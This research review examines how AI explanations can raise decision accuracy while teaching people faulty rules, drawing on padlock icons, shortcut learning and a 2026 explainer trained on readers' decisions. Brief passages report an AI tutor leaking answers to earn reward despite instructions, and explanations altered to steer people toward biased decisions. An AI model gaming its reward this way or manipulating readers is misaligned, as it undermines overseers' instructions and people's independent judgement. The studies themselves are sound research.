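# Finding the Cases Where Rules Learned from Explanations Fail

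## How an explanation can raise accuracy and still teach a faulty rule

AI systems that advise people often explain their answers. A system that predicts whether a message is fraudulent, or whether a student will pass a course, can show its answer with an explanation, or the explanation alone, and leave the decision to the person. To test whether such explanations help, researchers commonly have one group decide with them and another without them, then compare how often each group decides correctly.

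Explanations can raise the share of correct decisions people make and still teach them a faulty rule. Someone who reads a series of explanations may learn to look for a certain feature and draw a certain conclusion from it. This habit may give the right answer on almost every test case but the wrong one in kinds of cases the test didn't include. This report is about finding those cases. The problem is older than AI advice, and web browsers provide a familiar example.

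### The padlock

Security training has long encouraged people to look for the lock icon in a browser's address bar, according to the FBI's June 2019 notice *Cyber Actors Exploit 'Secure' Websites In Phishing Campaigns*. The icon means that the connection to the site is encrypted. The advice was once a sound way to avoid fraud, according to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *The HTTPS Designation Might Not Protect You After All*. Then criminals began to obtain certificates for their own sites, and the same article reports that about 49% of known phishing sites had the icon. The FBI now advises people not to trust a site just because it has the lock. iTnews' *Chrome to drop lock icon showing HTTPS status* reports that Google decided in 2023 to remove the icon from its Chrome browser, partly because most phishing sites displayed it too.

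An *explainer* is the system that produces explanations for people who must decide. It is usually a language model, but here it is the security training. The *recipient* is the person who reads the explanation and makes the decision. An *item* is one case with a correct answer, here a website the recipient has to judge. A *cue* is a feature of the item that a person uses to decide, here the lock. The *taught rule* is the rule recipients actually apply after seeing the explanations, whether or not any explanation states it. Here the taught rule might be that a site is safe if it has a lock and unsafe if it doesn't.

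An *agreement item* is one on which the taught rule gives the correct answer, such as a real bank's site with a lock or a crude scam page without one. A *conflict item* is one on which the rule gives a wrong answer, such as a phishing page with a valid certificate or an honest club page whose owner never set up encryption. A conflict item can be easy or difficult. For people who look only at the lock, a phishing page with a valid certificate is a conflict item even if its address is misspelt so plainly that any careful reader would catch it.

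### Why a test from the same source cannot expose the rule

Developers who tune an explainer normally measure accuracy on held-out items. This guards against a system that has merely memorised its training items, but not against a rule that works throughout the source of both sets. If the taught rule gives the correct answer on every item the source can produce, then every sample from that source, however large, consists of agreement items. A recipient who follows the taught rule then scores exactly as well as one who understands the task, so no analysis of the scores can distinguish them.

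Machine learning researchers have found the same problem in their own systems. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fitted these data: classify by shape, by size (the moons were smaller), or by location. The network learned to classify by location. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers placed the objects elsewhere. The paper calls such rules shortcuts. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) formally defines a shortcut as a rule *r* that matches the correct rule *f* on every input in the training domain but has a shorter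 description. A learner that favours the shortest rule consistent with its data will therefore learn a shortcut rather than *f*.

These results are about machines. Geirhos and colleagues see the same pattern in students who memorize a history book and do well on a multiple-choice exam. This makes it plausible that people who receive AI explanations show the pattern too, but doesn't establish it.

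Experiments on AI advice have tended to use tests that cannot detect the problem. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, observed that researchers typically split one dataset at random into training and test items. They argued for adding test items of a different make-up, such as younger defendants when an AI that predicts reoffending was trained on older ones. They were concerned with patterns learned by the AI that stop working on such items, but a random split also hides this failure in patterns learned by the person receiving the explanation. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) also drew the training and test texts for their explainer, which helps people spot AI-written text, from a single pool.

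An item can expose a shortcut if it separates the cue from the correct answer. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) uses such items to test robots that follow verbal instructions. The training data pair each task with an irrelevant visual cue, so a robot can succeed by reacting to the cue and ignoring the instruction. A same-source test keeps these pairings, which makes its items agreement items in the sense used here. A second test uses conflict items, in which the instruction calls for one task and the cue suggests another. The paper then counts how often the robot attempts the task that goes with the cue.

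### Splitting accuracy in two

Few real sources exclude conflict items altogether. More often they contain some, and the average buries them. Let *q* be the share of conflict items among the items people must decide, *a* their accuracy on agreement items and *b* their accuracy on conflict items. Overall accuracy *A* is then

A = (1 − q)a + qb

The following numbers are invented to show how the formula behaves. Without explanations, people get 65% of agreement items and 60% of conflict items right. With explanations, they rely on the taught rule, which raises their accuracy to 90% on agreement items but lowers it to 20% on conflict items.

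| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on agreement items (a) | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy on conflict items (b) | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Overall accuracy if q = 0.10 | 0.645 | 0.83 |
| Overall accuracy if q = 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.55 |

The explanations look like a large success on a test where one item in ten is a conflict item, because total errors over 1,000 items fall from 355 to 170. But errors on the 100 conflict items double from 40 to 80, and their share of all errors rises from about one in nine to nearly half.

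The explanations add 0.25 to accuracy on agreement items and subtract 0.40 on conflict items, so the net change is 0.25(1 − *q*) − 0.40*q*, or 0.25 − 0.65*q*. They therefore lower overall accuracy once *q* exceeds 0.25/0.65, about 0.38. In general, the threshold is the gain on agreement items divided by the sum of that gain and the loss on conflict items. The calculation assumes that *a* and *b* stay fixed as *q* changes, which may be too pessimistic where people get feedback, since they might drop a rule that repeatedly leads them to wrong answers.

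When conflict items are very rare, a test may contain none. If they make up one item in a hundred, a random test of 100 items has a better than one-in-three chance of including none.

It matters, too, that *q* belongs to the population of items and can move while the taught rule stays the same. Bad spelling used to be a fair sign of a fraudulent message. The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) warned that criminals now use AI to limit such errors, and in CU Anschutz's *AI-Powered Phishing Threats* (2026) a university medical campus tells its staff and students that poor grammar and spelling are no longer reliable indicators. People who still go by spelling are using the rule that used to serve them. (The padlock figures above show the same drift, though the share of phishing sites with a lock is not itself *q*, which would have to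 count every site a person visits.)

Experiments have found something close to the constructed pattern. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked people to judge claims based on Wikipedia, some of them with the help of explanations from GPT-3.5. Overall accuracy rose from 59% to 74% with the explanations. It rose from 61% to 87% when the explanation's verdict was right, as it was 78% of the time, but fell from 49% to 35% when the verdict was wrong. The break-even point for those figures, by the formula, is about 65% wrong explanations. Only 22% were wrong, so the explanations helped on average, but they still made people worse than chance on the claims where the explanation was wrong. Each condition had only 16 participants.

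Later studies with newer models agree in part. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) had high-school graduates judge AI answers to hard science and mathematics problems, half of them wrong by design. An explanation arguing for the answer raised overall accuracy from 53.8% to 58.3%. Acceptance of correct answers rose from 60.4% to 74.0%, and acceptance of wrong ones from 54.2% to 58.0%, though the second increase is too small to rely on. In the larger experiment in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), narrative explanations made the 320 participants follow the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong, with no meaningful change in accuracy.

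Some explanations avoid this trade-off. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Compared with the AI's answer alone, a language model's explanations raised people's agreement with correct answers from 62.5% to 89.2% and their recovery from wrong answers from 27.5% to 47.5%. These explanations seem to have helped people check the reasoning.

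All four studies sort items by whether the AI was right, not by whether they are agreement or conflict items. A wrong explanation misleads people about the item it accompanies, but people can apply a rule they have learned even to items with a correct explanation or no explanation. The experiments show that an average can hide a loss, but they do not measure what rule people learned.

### The stated rule, the model's rule and the taught rule

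The rule stated or suggested in an explanation can differ from the rule the AI system uses, and the recipient may learn a third. The system "uses" a rule in the loose sense that something in its workings produces the answer.

The padlock icon shows how far a recipient's understanding can drift from an honest statement. Here the browser is the explainer. It shows the icon when the connection is encrypted, and the panel behind the icon says that the connection is secure, so the stated rule matches the one the software follows. In *It builds trust with the customers*, Google researchers von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark surveyed 1,880 Chrome users and asked what the icon meant, allowing several answers. Only 11% chose just the security of the connection, while 74% said that the website was secure and 51% that it was safe to enter data there. The icon also affected what people said they would do.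 The researchers randomly assigned respondents to see a mock web shop with or without the padlock; 74% of those who saw the padlock said they would probably continue with their order, against 50% of those who didn't. These are stated intentions about an invented shop, but they suggest that people not only misunderstand the padlock but also use it as a cue when deciding whether to buy.

The rule an explanation states can also differ from the rule the model uses. In an experiment by Palod and colleagues, one model answered problems and a different model wrote explanations supporting the answers. Participants rated 83% of those explanations helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, but only 56.5% of the answering model's own reasoning traces, the intermediate text it generates before it answers. People's sense that they understand a model therefore seems to be poor evidence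 of how it works.

Some explanations don't state a decision rule. The hints in the text-detection study describe what to look for without giving a verdict, but Shu and colleagues note that the wording can still imply one.

The search for failing items concerns only the rule that the explanation teaches, because people use that rule to make decisions. Whether an explanation faithfully reports how a model works is an important, well-studied question, but a separate one, since people can learn a bad rule from a faithful explanation or a good rule from an invented one. The taught rule can also fail on items where the AI is correct, so the search has to go beyond the AI's errors. For example, when a phishing site has a valid certificate, the browser correctly indicates that the connection is encrypted, but a visitor who concludes that the site is trustworthy is wrong.

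### The procedure

Finding where a taught rule fails takes three steps. No known published study carries out all three on a single explainer, and the evidence for the steps comes largely from separate fields.

1. **Infer the rule.** Investigators work out which cue recipients use and what they conclude from it. Until they have at least a guess, they cannot sort items into agreement and conflict items, and *a* and *b* remain unknown even when *A* is known precisely.
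2. **Search for failing items.** People or machines look for items on which that rule gives the wrong answer, including items that the original source rarely or never produces. New recipients then decide those items with and without having seen the explanations, since a rule that fails on paper may do no damage if people abandon it when it looks wrong.
3. **Judge whether the failures are fair.** Every rule of thumb fails somewhere, and a determined searcher can always build an item to defeat it. A failure counts for little if the item is unrealistic, has no settled answer or would have defeated anyone, with or without the explanations.

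## An explainer trained on readers' decisions

In October 2026 Shu and colleagues published a method for training an explainer on the decisions people make after reading its explanations. Developers usually reward an explainer for things like reaching the right answer itself or writing explanations that a judge prefers. Here the reward rises when an explanation makes a reader more likely to decide correctly. The reward doesn't depend on how the reader reaches the decision, so an explanation that teaches a shortcut can receive as much reward as one that teaches the task. This is the closest known study to the situation described above. The method improved people's decisions, as intended, but the researchers did not test what rule people had learned.

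Participants had to say whether a person or an AI had written a short social-media post.

### Posts, hints and decisions

The human texts were Reddit posts of 50 to 250 words. To make the AI texts, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 summarize Reddit posts in one to three sentences each, then write a new post of a set length from each summary alone. They told it to write like an active Reddit user and avoid familiar signs of AI writing, such as bullet points, emojis and lists of three. The full dataset had 4,520 texts, about half of them human. The researchers used 60% of the texts to collect decisions, 25% to train the explainer and 15% for the final test.

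The explanations were hints, each a list of two to six points. Each point begins "Look for" and describes a kind of wording, often with an example from the post. Shu and colleagues left out verdicts to avoid anchoring readers. They chose the format partly so that readers would go back to the post and check whether it contained the wording described.

Models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families wrote the first hints. With these hints, 2,452 people made 21,263 decisions and saw the correct answer after each one. They were right 51.3% of the time, about what guessing would give. Depending on which model wrote the hints, people recognised 56% to 66% of the human texts but only 37% to 47% of the AI texts.

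### The simulated reader and the reward

Training an explainer takes far more trial hints than people could judge. The researchers therefore used the collected decisions to train a *simulated reader*, a model that takes a post and a hint and predicts the probability that a person who read both would answer "AI". It predicted 71.0% of individual decisions correctly, compared with 60.8% for a version given only the post. This suggests that people's decisions depended on the hint as well as the post.

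The reward for a hint is

reward = 1 + log *q*

where *q* is the probability, according to the simulated reader, that a person would give the correct answer. With natural logarithms, a hint that makes the correct answer certain earns 1. A hint that leaves the odds even earns about 0.31, and one that leaves the correct answer a 10% chance earns about −1.30. Raising *q* from 10% to 20% is worth as much as raising it from 40% to 80%, so training pushes hardest against hints that badly mislead. The researchers acknowledge that this differs from maximising expected accuracy, which would use *q* itself, and suggest comparing the two. They also clip extreme rewards and subtract a small penalty for length.

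The explainer is a version of Qwen 3.6, an open language model. During training, it receives only the post and writes eight hints. The simulated reader scores the hints, and an update makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The correct answer is used only to compute the reward. Because all eight hints are about the same post, the best-scoring hint is the one that moves the simulated reader furthest towards that post's correct answer. The reward favours wording that amounts to a verdict, even though the format forbids stating one outright.

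The same tension has appeared in tutoring. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025), an AI tutor earned a reward when simulated students solved problems. With no penalty for giving away solutions, it got the best student results by leaking answers. Tutors trained with a low penalty often leaked answers even when told not to, sometimes through fragments such as "2+3=?". A higher penalty reduced both the leaks and the students' success. A hint about authorship can leak the answer through its choice of adjectives, which is harder to notice.

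Earlier work had also shown that a model of readers can be used to steer them toward either correct or biased decisions. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, trained such models on the decisions of 272 people across four tasks. They then altered the importance scores in an AI's explanations until the model predicted a decision they had chosen in advance. When they chose decisions that were probably correct, people's accuracy improved in three of the four tasks, compared with ordinary explanations. When they chose decisions biased against a group, people's decisions became measurably less fair in three of the four. Participants rated the altered explanations as no less transparent or useful than ordinary ones. More correct decisions are therefore weak evidence that readers have understood the task, since the same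 technique can steer them toward whatever decisions its designer picks.

### The randomised experiment

For the final test, Shu and colleagues recruited 693 people and randomly assigned each to receive hints from one of four explainers, all built from the same Qwen model. Participants judged about 11 posts each, which gave 7,455 decisions on 678 posts. The first explainer was the one described above. The second was trained the same way, except that its simulated reader learned from decisions Qwen made while posing as a participant. The third was rewarded when its own verdict on the post was correct. The fourth learned from another model's choices between pairs of hints.

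The accuracies below are estimates from a statistical model that adjusts for the difficulty of particular posts and the skill of particular participants.

| What the explainer learned from | Participants | Human texts | AI texts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's decisions | 230 | 66.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% |
| A model's simulated decisions | 136 | 61.8% | 48.2% | 55.1% |
| The correctness of its own verdicts | 119 | 61.0% | 48.1% | 54.6% |
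| A model's preferences between hints | 208 | 57.6% | 44.3% | 51.0% |

Most of the advantage comes from the AI texts, where the first explainer's readers were 12.5 points ahead of the second's. On human texts they were 4.8 points ahead, and their differences from the second and third explainers' readers are small enough to be due to chance.

The group sizes raise a doubt about the comparison. The four groups had 230, 208, 136 and 119 people, and random assignment with equal odds would produce a split this uneven less than once in a billion tries. The researchers attribute the imbalance to random assignment. If they deliberately gave some groups higher odds, the comparison is still fair. But if people dropped out more often with some kinds of hint, the remaining participants may not be comparable across groups.

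The third explainer's verdicts were right 85.7% of the time in testing, but people who used its hints barely beat chance, so accurate verdicts evidently don't guarantee useful hints.

For the second explainer, the model Qwen replaced people as the source of decisions. Posing as a participant, Qwen was right in 76.4% of its decisions, compared with 51.3% for people on the same pool of posts. Shu and colleagues suspect that it already knew how to recognise AI text. If so, it hardly needed the hints, and its decisions reveal little about which hints would help a reader who does need them. The simulated reader trained on Qwen's decisions predicted them very closely, with a log loss (a measure of prediction error) of 0.13, against 0.50 for the one trained on people's decisions, but this shows only that Qwen is more predictable than people.

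*StudentSim* (2026), the work most closely related to this study, reports a similar result in chess. A tutor rewarded by a simulated student trained for the purpose did better than one rewarded by GPT-5.4 playing the student, and people who used the tutor also benefited.

### What the trained hints look like

One human post in the test came from a film graduate facing a fourth year of unemployment. The trained explainer's hint listed "highly specific autobiographical details" and "grammatical awkwardness and non-idiomatic wording" as features to look for. Its hint for a post by a job-seeking MBA graduate included "self-corrections, hedging, and imperfect wording".

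For an AI-written post about a student who has to build a computer processor for a final project, the explainer trained on readers' decisions pointed readers to "carefully balanced disclaimers", "emotionally calibrated appeals" and "smooth, progressively structured sentences". The other three explainers pointed to features such as vulnerability and conversational filler, which most people would take as signs of a human author.

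All four hints for this post quote the student's remark that a scholarship depends on good grades, but they describe it differently. The trained explainer presents it as an emotionally calibrated appeal "tied to credibility", while the explainer rewarded for its own verdicts lists it under "emotional vulnerability and personal stakes". The trained explainer also mentions hedging in its hint for the MBA graduate and, as "conversational hedging", in its hint for an AI post about moving from construction into tech. Hedging alone therefore wouldn't tell a reader whether a person or an AI wrote a post. These examples cover only four posts, which the researchers chose, but they suggest that much of the useful information is in the hint's tone.

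### Three rules readers could have learned

At least three rules could produce the improvement.

Under the *polish rule*, a reader treats polished, evenly balanced writing as AI and rougher writing as human. A reader who has learned the rule from the hints could keep using it without them, because the cue is in the post. The rule fails on careful human writing and on AI text made deliberately rough.

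A reader using the *flaw rule* concludes that a person wrote the post if the hint mentions mistakes or awkward phrasing. The rule fails whenever an AI post contains a few slips and the explainer lists them.

A reader who follows the *hint rule* gives whichever answer the hint as a whole seems to suggest. The reader doesn't need a view about how AI writes, and is wrong whenever the explainer has misjudged the post. The flaw rule is similar but narrower, since naming flaws is one way a hint can suggest a human author.

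The hint rule is the easiest of the three to underestimate because it can work without anyone learning anything about writing. Suppose every hint conveyed a verdict, and these verdicts were right 85.7% of the time, as the third explainer's were. If readers followed the hint in 38% of their decisions and guessed in the rest, their accuracy would be 0.38 × 0.857 + 0.62 × 0.5, or about 64%, which is what the experiment found. Because the inputs are borrowed, this is an illustration, not an estimate of how many readers followed the hints.

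An experiment by Palod and colleagues gives independent reason to think people do rely on an explanation in this way. Participants were more likely to accept the AI's answer when they saw an argument for it, but when they saw arguments on both sides, the acceptance rate was 57.3%, the same as with no explanation.

The polish rule also has some indirect support. Participants in Shu and colleagues' experiment became more accurate by roughly two percentage points over ten posts. They were learning something, though it could just as well have been how to read the hints.

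### Why the results fit all three

In a typical case the three rules agree, so readers give the same answer whichever rule they follow. For example, an AI post is smooth, the trained explainer's hint describes it as smooth and mentions no mistakes, and the hint as a whole suggests AI.

Such cases are common because the test posts came from the same pool as the training posts. One model wrote every AI post in the pool, following one set of instructions, so polish could be a good cue there but a poor one for other models or instructions. The way the pool was made may also have created some cues. For example, the trained explainer's hint for the processor post includes the phrase "broad technical references without concrete procedural details". A model writing from a summary of a few sentences has few concrete details to use, but an AI post produced in some other way might have many.

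The rules do conflict on some posts in the pool, because explainers sometimes misread a post. For the first round of decisions, Shu and colleagues sorted hints by vocabulary, counting words such as "balanced", "calibrated" and "smooth" as AI-focused, and words such as "awkward", "error" and "typo" as human-focused. People were right 65.3% of the time when an AI post came with an AI-focused hint, and 37.3% of the time when it came with a human-focused one.

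The researchers caution that the 28-point gap comes from an observational comparison, which does not separate the effect of the hint from that of the post. Some AI posts are rougher and more convincing than others. Such a post would tend to get a human-focused hint, and it would also fool a reader who relied on the polish rule and ignored the hint. The comparison also does not separate the flaw rule from the hint rule, because the human-focused list consists largely of words for mistakes.

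The experiment also had no group without hints. The page where people took part, Northwestern University's *AI or Human?*, states that a hint will accompany each text, and all four groups in the final test received hints. Two of the researchers had earlier explained why a comparison with people who get no hints matters. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) defines the behavioural value of an explanation as people's performance with it minus their performance without it. The paper applies this definition to an older experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that mattered to an AI model raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7. Without the random highlights for comparison, researchers might have wrongly attributed most of the 10-point gain to the information in the model's highlights.

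It is also unsafe to assume that people without hints would score 50%. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) found that 1,054 participants could not distinguish AI-written news from human-written news, which would support the assumption if Reddit posts are similar. But *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) found that frequent users of AI writing tools detect AI text very well without training; the majority vote of five such people was wrong on only one of 300 articles. Shu and colleagues collected no demographic information, so the share of frequent users among their participants is unknown. Participants who already had the polish rule in mind could have applied it without learning anything from the hints.

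A group without help is practicable. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *ComplLLM*, a study by an overlapping team, included one when they asked 232 people to judge whether conversations with an AI were toxic. Everyone saw the judgement of one group of annotators, and in some trials they also saw short signals from a language model trained to pick out information which that judgement had missed. Accuracy was 60.9% with the signals and 49.8% without them, so the gain over no help is known. (The training reward there was the information a perfectly rational reader could extract, whereas Shu and colleagues rewarded the predicted decisions of actual people.)

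Finally, nobody judged posts after the hints had stopped. Of the three rules, only the polish rule can be applied to a post without a hint, and the experiment never tested it alone on such posts.

### Comparisons that would separate them

The most direct approach is to keep the post fixed and change the hint. The post could be a polished one that also contains one small slip and a few personal details, so that every hint in the table below is true of it. The hints would then be assigned at random. Those in the table are invented.

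| Hint | Polish rule | Flaw rule | Hint rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Look for smooth, evenly balanced sentences." | AI | no answer | AI |
| "Look for personal details only someone who was there would mention." | AI | no answer | human |
| "Look for a typo that seems planted in otherwise smooth writing." | AI | human | AI |
| "Look for small slips such as a missing word." | AI | human | human |

The first hint resembles what the trained explainer produces for AI posts and is the least useful for telling the rules apart. Comparing it with the second hint separates the polish rule from the hint rule, because people who go by polish should answer "AI" both times, while people who follow the hint should switch. Comparing the first and third hints separates the polish rule from the flaw rule in the same way. The third hint separates the flaw rule from the hint rule, because it mentions a mistake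 but still suggests an AI author.

A hint about slips may make the post itself seem less polished, so it could sway even a reader who relies on polish. Testing people without hints avoids this problem. If people who practised with hints then judge posts more accurately without them than people who never had hints, they must have learned something about the posts, and neither the flaw rule nor the hint rule can explain that. This test cannot separate those two rules from each other, so it would have to be run alongside the comparison of hints.

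An easier check would use the decisions already collected. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested whether explanations help an observer predict a model's answer or merely give it away, by comparing predictions from the input alone, the explanation alone and both together. They estimated that human-written explanations gave the answer away about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another. Shu and colleagues tested their simulated reader with the post alone and with both the post and the hint, but not with the hint alone. If a simulated reader that had only the hint could predict people's decisions nearly as well as the full version's 71.0%, that would count against the polish rule as the main explanation, though not decisively, because a hint also carries information about its post. Shu and colleagues have released their decision data and the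 trained explainer, so other researchers could run this check and the experiments above without training a new explainer.

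## What people keep from an explanation once it is gone

The text-detection experiment did not test readers after removing the hints, so it could not show whether they had learned anything they could use without them. Other researchers have removed the AI and tested people again. People sometimes keep a rule they learned, whether right or wrong, but much of their improvement while an AI is present comes from copying its answers.

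Someone who has worked with an AI may have learned a rule about the subject, such as "a building with flowing, plantlike ornament is Art Nouveau", or a rule about the AI, such as "it is bad at questions about flowers". Or they may have learned only a habit of accepting whatever the AI suggests. The hint rule described earlier is one such habit.

| What the person has acquired | With the AI present | With the AI gone |
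|---|---|---|
| A rule about the subject | Can reject advice that contradicts the rule | Keeps applying the rule, even where it is wrong |
| A rule about when the AI errs | Accepts some advice and rejects the rest | Has no advice to apply it to |
| A habit of deferring | Accepts right and wrong advice alike | Falls back on what they knew before |

A person can acquire more than one of these.

### Learning about the subject while still deferring

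In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose the best of seven exercises for invented characters. One character, Natalie, is 62 and retired, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and likes indoor group activities. The 628 participants chose for five characters without help, then for 14 with whatever help their group received, then for five more without help.

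In one group, the AI recommended an exercise and listed the reasons for it. Another group saw a contrastive explanation, which compared the AI's choice with a mistake people were likely to make. To find that mistake, the researchers trained a model on the choices of people who had no help and took its most likely wrong answer. In Natalie's case, that answer was resistance training. According to the explanation, resistance training may build more muscle, but Pilates, the AI's choice, does more for flexibility.

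On the final five characters, people who had seen these contrastive explanations chose the best exercise 47% of the time, compared with 39% after ordinary explanations and 32% for people who never had an AI. These figures adjust for scores on the first five characters, and guessing would give 14%. The gap between contrastive and ordinary explanations is statistically significant, but the gap between ordinary explanations and no AI is not. A fourth group, whose explanations compared the AI's choice with a random exercise, scored 41%, and a fifth, who chose first and then read a comparison with their own choice, scored 43%.

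The comparisons with the no-AI group are less reliable than the others, because the researchers excluded people who scored below 20% from the AI groups but not from the no-AI group. This may have made the AI groups look slightly better.

For four of the 14 characters, the simulated AI wrongly recommended the exercise untrained people tended to favour and gave reasons for it. Participants followed these wrong suggestions 58% of the time with either kind of explanation. People learned more about choosing exercises from the contrastive explanations, but they were just as willing to accept bad advice. A total score on the final five characters cannot show whether anyone learned something false from the explanations for the four wrong suggestions.

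Ordinary explanations may teach little because people can take the recommendation and skip the reasons. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, compared learning from explanations with and without a recommendation. According to Buçinca and colleagues, explanations that came with a recommendation did not help people get better at deciding for themselves, even when they contained facts people could have learned from, but people did learn from explanations that came without one. Hints without a recommendation, like those in the text-detection study, might therefore teach people more than the usual format does, which could help or harm their later decisions.

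### Learning when the AI is wrong

Some training aims to teach people about the AI rather than the subject. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2022) recruited 150 crowd workers to answer questions about short passages. The researchers built a simulated AI that was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others, then tried to teach 50 of the workers which topics it got right.

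An algorithm chose the nine teaching questions that would most reduce a learner's errors, assuming that learners treat a new question like similar ones they have already seen. For each question, the worker gave an answer and saw both the correct answer and the AI's. The worker then saw two contrasting examples and a list of words typical of the topic, and wrote down a lesson, such as that the AI is bad at chemistry and flowers. In the test, workers could answer each of 15 new questions themselves or hand it to the AI without seeing its answer.

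The scores measure, out of 100, how closely an answer's words match the correct ones. Taught workers averaged 58.2. A group of 50 who were not taught, but could see the AI's answers during the test, averaged 57.6. Another 50, taught with examples chosen by an older method, averaged 52.9.

Without knowing the scores, the researchers read the lessons that the 50 taught workers had written and judged that 25 workers had correctly identified the AI's strengths and weaknesses. These workers averaged 62.8, and the other 25 averaged 53.5. Some of that difference may be due to reading ability, since workers weren't randomly assigned to the two groups. Many in the lower-scoring group had written something too broad, such as that the AI is good at "people" when it was good only at a particular group of musicians. With the older selection method, only 14 of 50 workers drew the right lessons.

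Even workers with the right lessons did not consistently act on them. If they had handed over only questions on the AI's good topics, nearly all the answers they got from it would have been correct. Instead, they averaged 53.4 on the questions they handed over, not far above the 46.7 the AI scored across the whole test. On the questions they answered themselves, they did better than workers with the wrong lessons, averaging 73.9 against 60.6. Each worker's lessons stayed on the screen throughout, so forgetting cannot explain the poor choices, and the experiment doesn't show what workers would have remembered.

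### From a fact about a model to a belief about the world

A true explanation of a model can suggest a false rule about the subject. A counterfactual explanation names a change in the input that would have changed the model's output, for example "If Tom had owned an office plant, the AI system would have predicted a higher salary." This could be true of a model that has found a correlation between plants and pay, but it doesn't show that buying a plant would raise Tom's salary.

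Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested whether people draw that conclusion. They asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted to earn more. For each of nine factors, including an advanced degree, a smart watch and expensive haircuts, participants rated from 0 to 100 whether they would expect people with it to earn more and whether they would recommend it to Tom. One group heard nothing about an AI, another learned that an AI using these factors had predicted a low salary, and a third also saw a counterfactual explanation for each factor.

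People who saw the explanations recommended the factors more strongly than either of the other groups did. But they did not rate the factors as better predictors of salary than people who saw only the AI's prediction did. The explanations therefore seem to have changed what people thought would raise Tom's salary, beyond any effect on what they thought went along with a high salary. The effect did not appear for education or employment sector, which people already regarded as causes.

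A second experiment with 271 people found the effect again. It also tested a note explaining that AI systems learn correlations, which need not be causes. When people who saw explanations were also given the note, their recommendations were roughly as strong as those of people who saw only the prediction.

These experiments show how a bad rule could start, but not that anyone kept it, because participants never had to advise a second friend without the AI. The explanation was also on the screen when they gave their ratings, so some may have been deferring to it.

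### Wrong reasons for right answers

Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, tested people after removing the explanations. They asked 160 people to classify photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Everyone classified six photographs alone, then 12 in the main stage, then six new ones alone. In the main stage, one group of 40 had no AI, another saw an AI's answer, and two saw the answer with an explanation written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The answer was always right, but one of these last two groups always saw a wrong explanation, which mentioned things visible in the photograph but gave reasons that belonged to a different style.

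At the end, participants described each style in their own words. A language model graded the descriptions, and its grades agreed well with those of two human coders.

| Support in the main stage | Main stage | Alone afterwards | Change from first test | Grade for descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | −2.9 points | 57.2% |
| Answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% | +13.8 points | 62.4% |
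| Answer and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | +13.7 points | 60.0% |
| Answer and incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | +11.2 points | 54.6% |

The paper describes a "misinformation effect" that impairs people's ability to do the task after the AI is gone, but the final test gives this little support. The researchers had predicted that people who read incorrect explanations would do worse alone than the other groups, but the data did not support this. They finished 12 points ahead of the group with no AI. They finished nine points behind the people who read correct explanations, but that gap could be due to chance. It also partly reflects where the groups began, because the changes in the table imply that the correct-explanation group was already about seven points ahead on the first test.

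People probably improved despite the wrong reasons because they had other ways to learn. They could learn from twelve correctly labelled photographs, and they could open an accurate description of the three styles at any time during the main stage. In ordinary use, someone might have only the explanation.

The wrong explanations had a clearer effect on the written descriptions. People who had read wrong explanations got lower grades than people who had seen only the AI's answers, though the differences from the other two groups could be due to chance. Perhaps they had learned a wrong description of the styles but could still recognise them by eye. That would do no harm on photographs like those in the test, but it might on buildings where following the description would give a different answer from judging by eye.

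### An error that outlasts the AI

The clearest evidence that people can keep a wrong rule comes from experiments that used no explanations. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) showed people pictures of invented tissue samples, each made of 2,500 dark and light cells. Participants had to diagnose a fictitious disease by deciding whether most cells were dark or light, and they first had to pass a practice test on this rule. A simulated AI then suggested a diagnosis for each sample. Its suggestions were correct except on samples with 40% dark cells, which it always diagnosed as though most of the cells were dark.

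In the first experiment, with 169 students, those who had the AI misjudged 2.2 of the ten critical samples on average, compared with 0.7 for those who worked alone. The second experiment, with 199 people, added 25 samples that everyone judged without the AI. People who had used the AI misjudged 35% of the critical samples while it was present and 18% after it was gone, compared with 6% and 5% in the same phases for people who never had it. The AI added about 29 percentage points to the error rate while it was present and 13 afterwards. Deference to the AI can account for the part that disappeared, while the remaining 13 points may reflect something people had learned.

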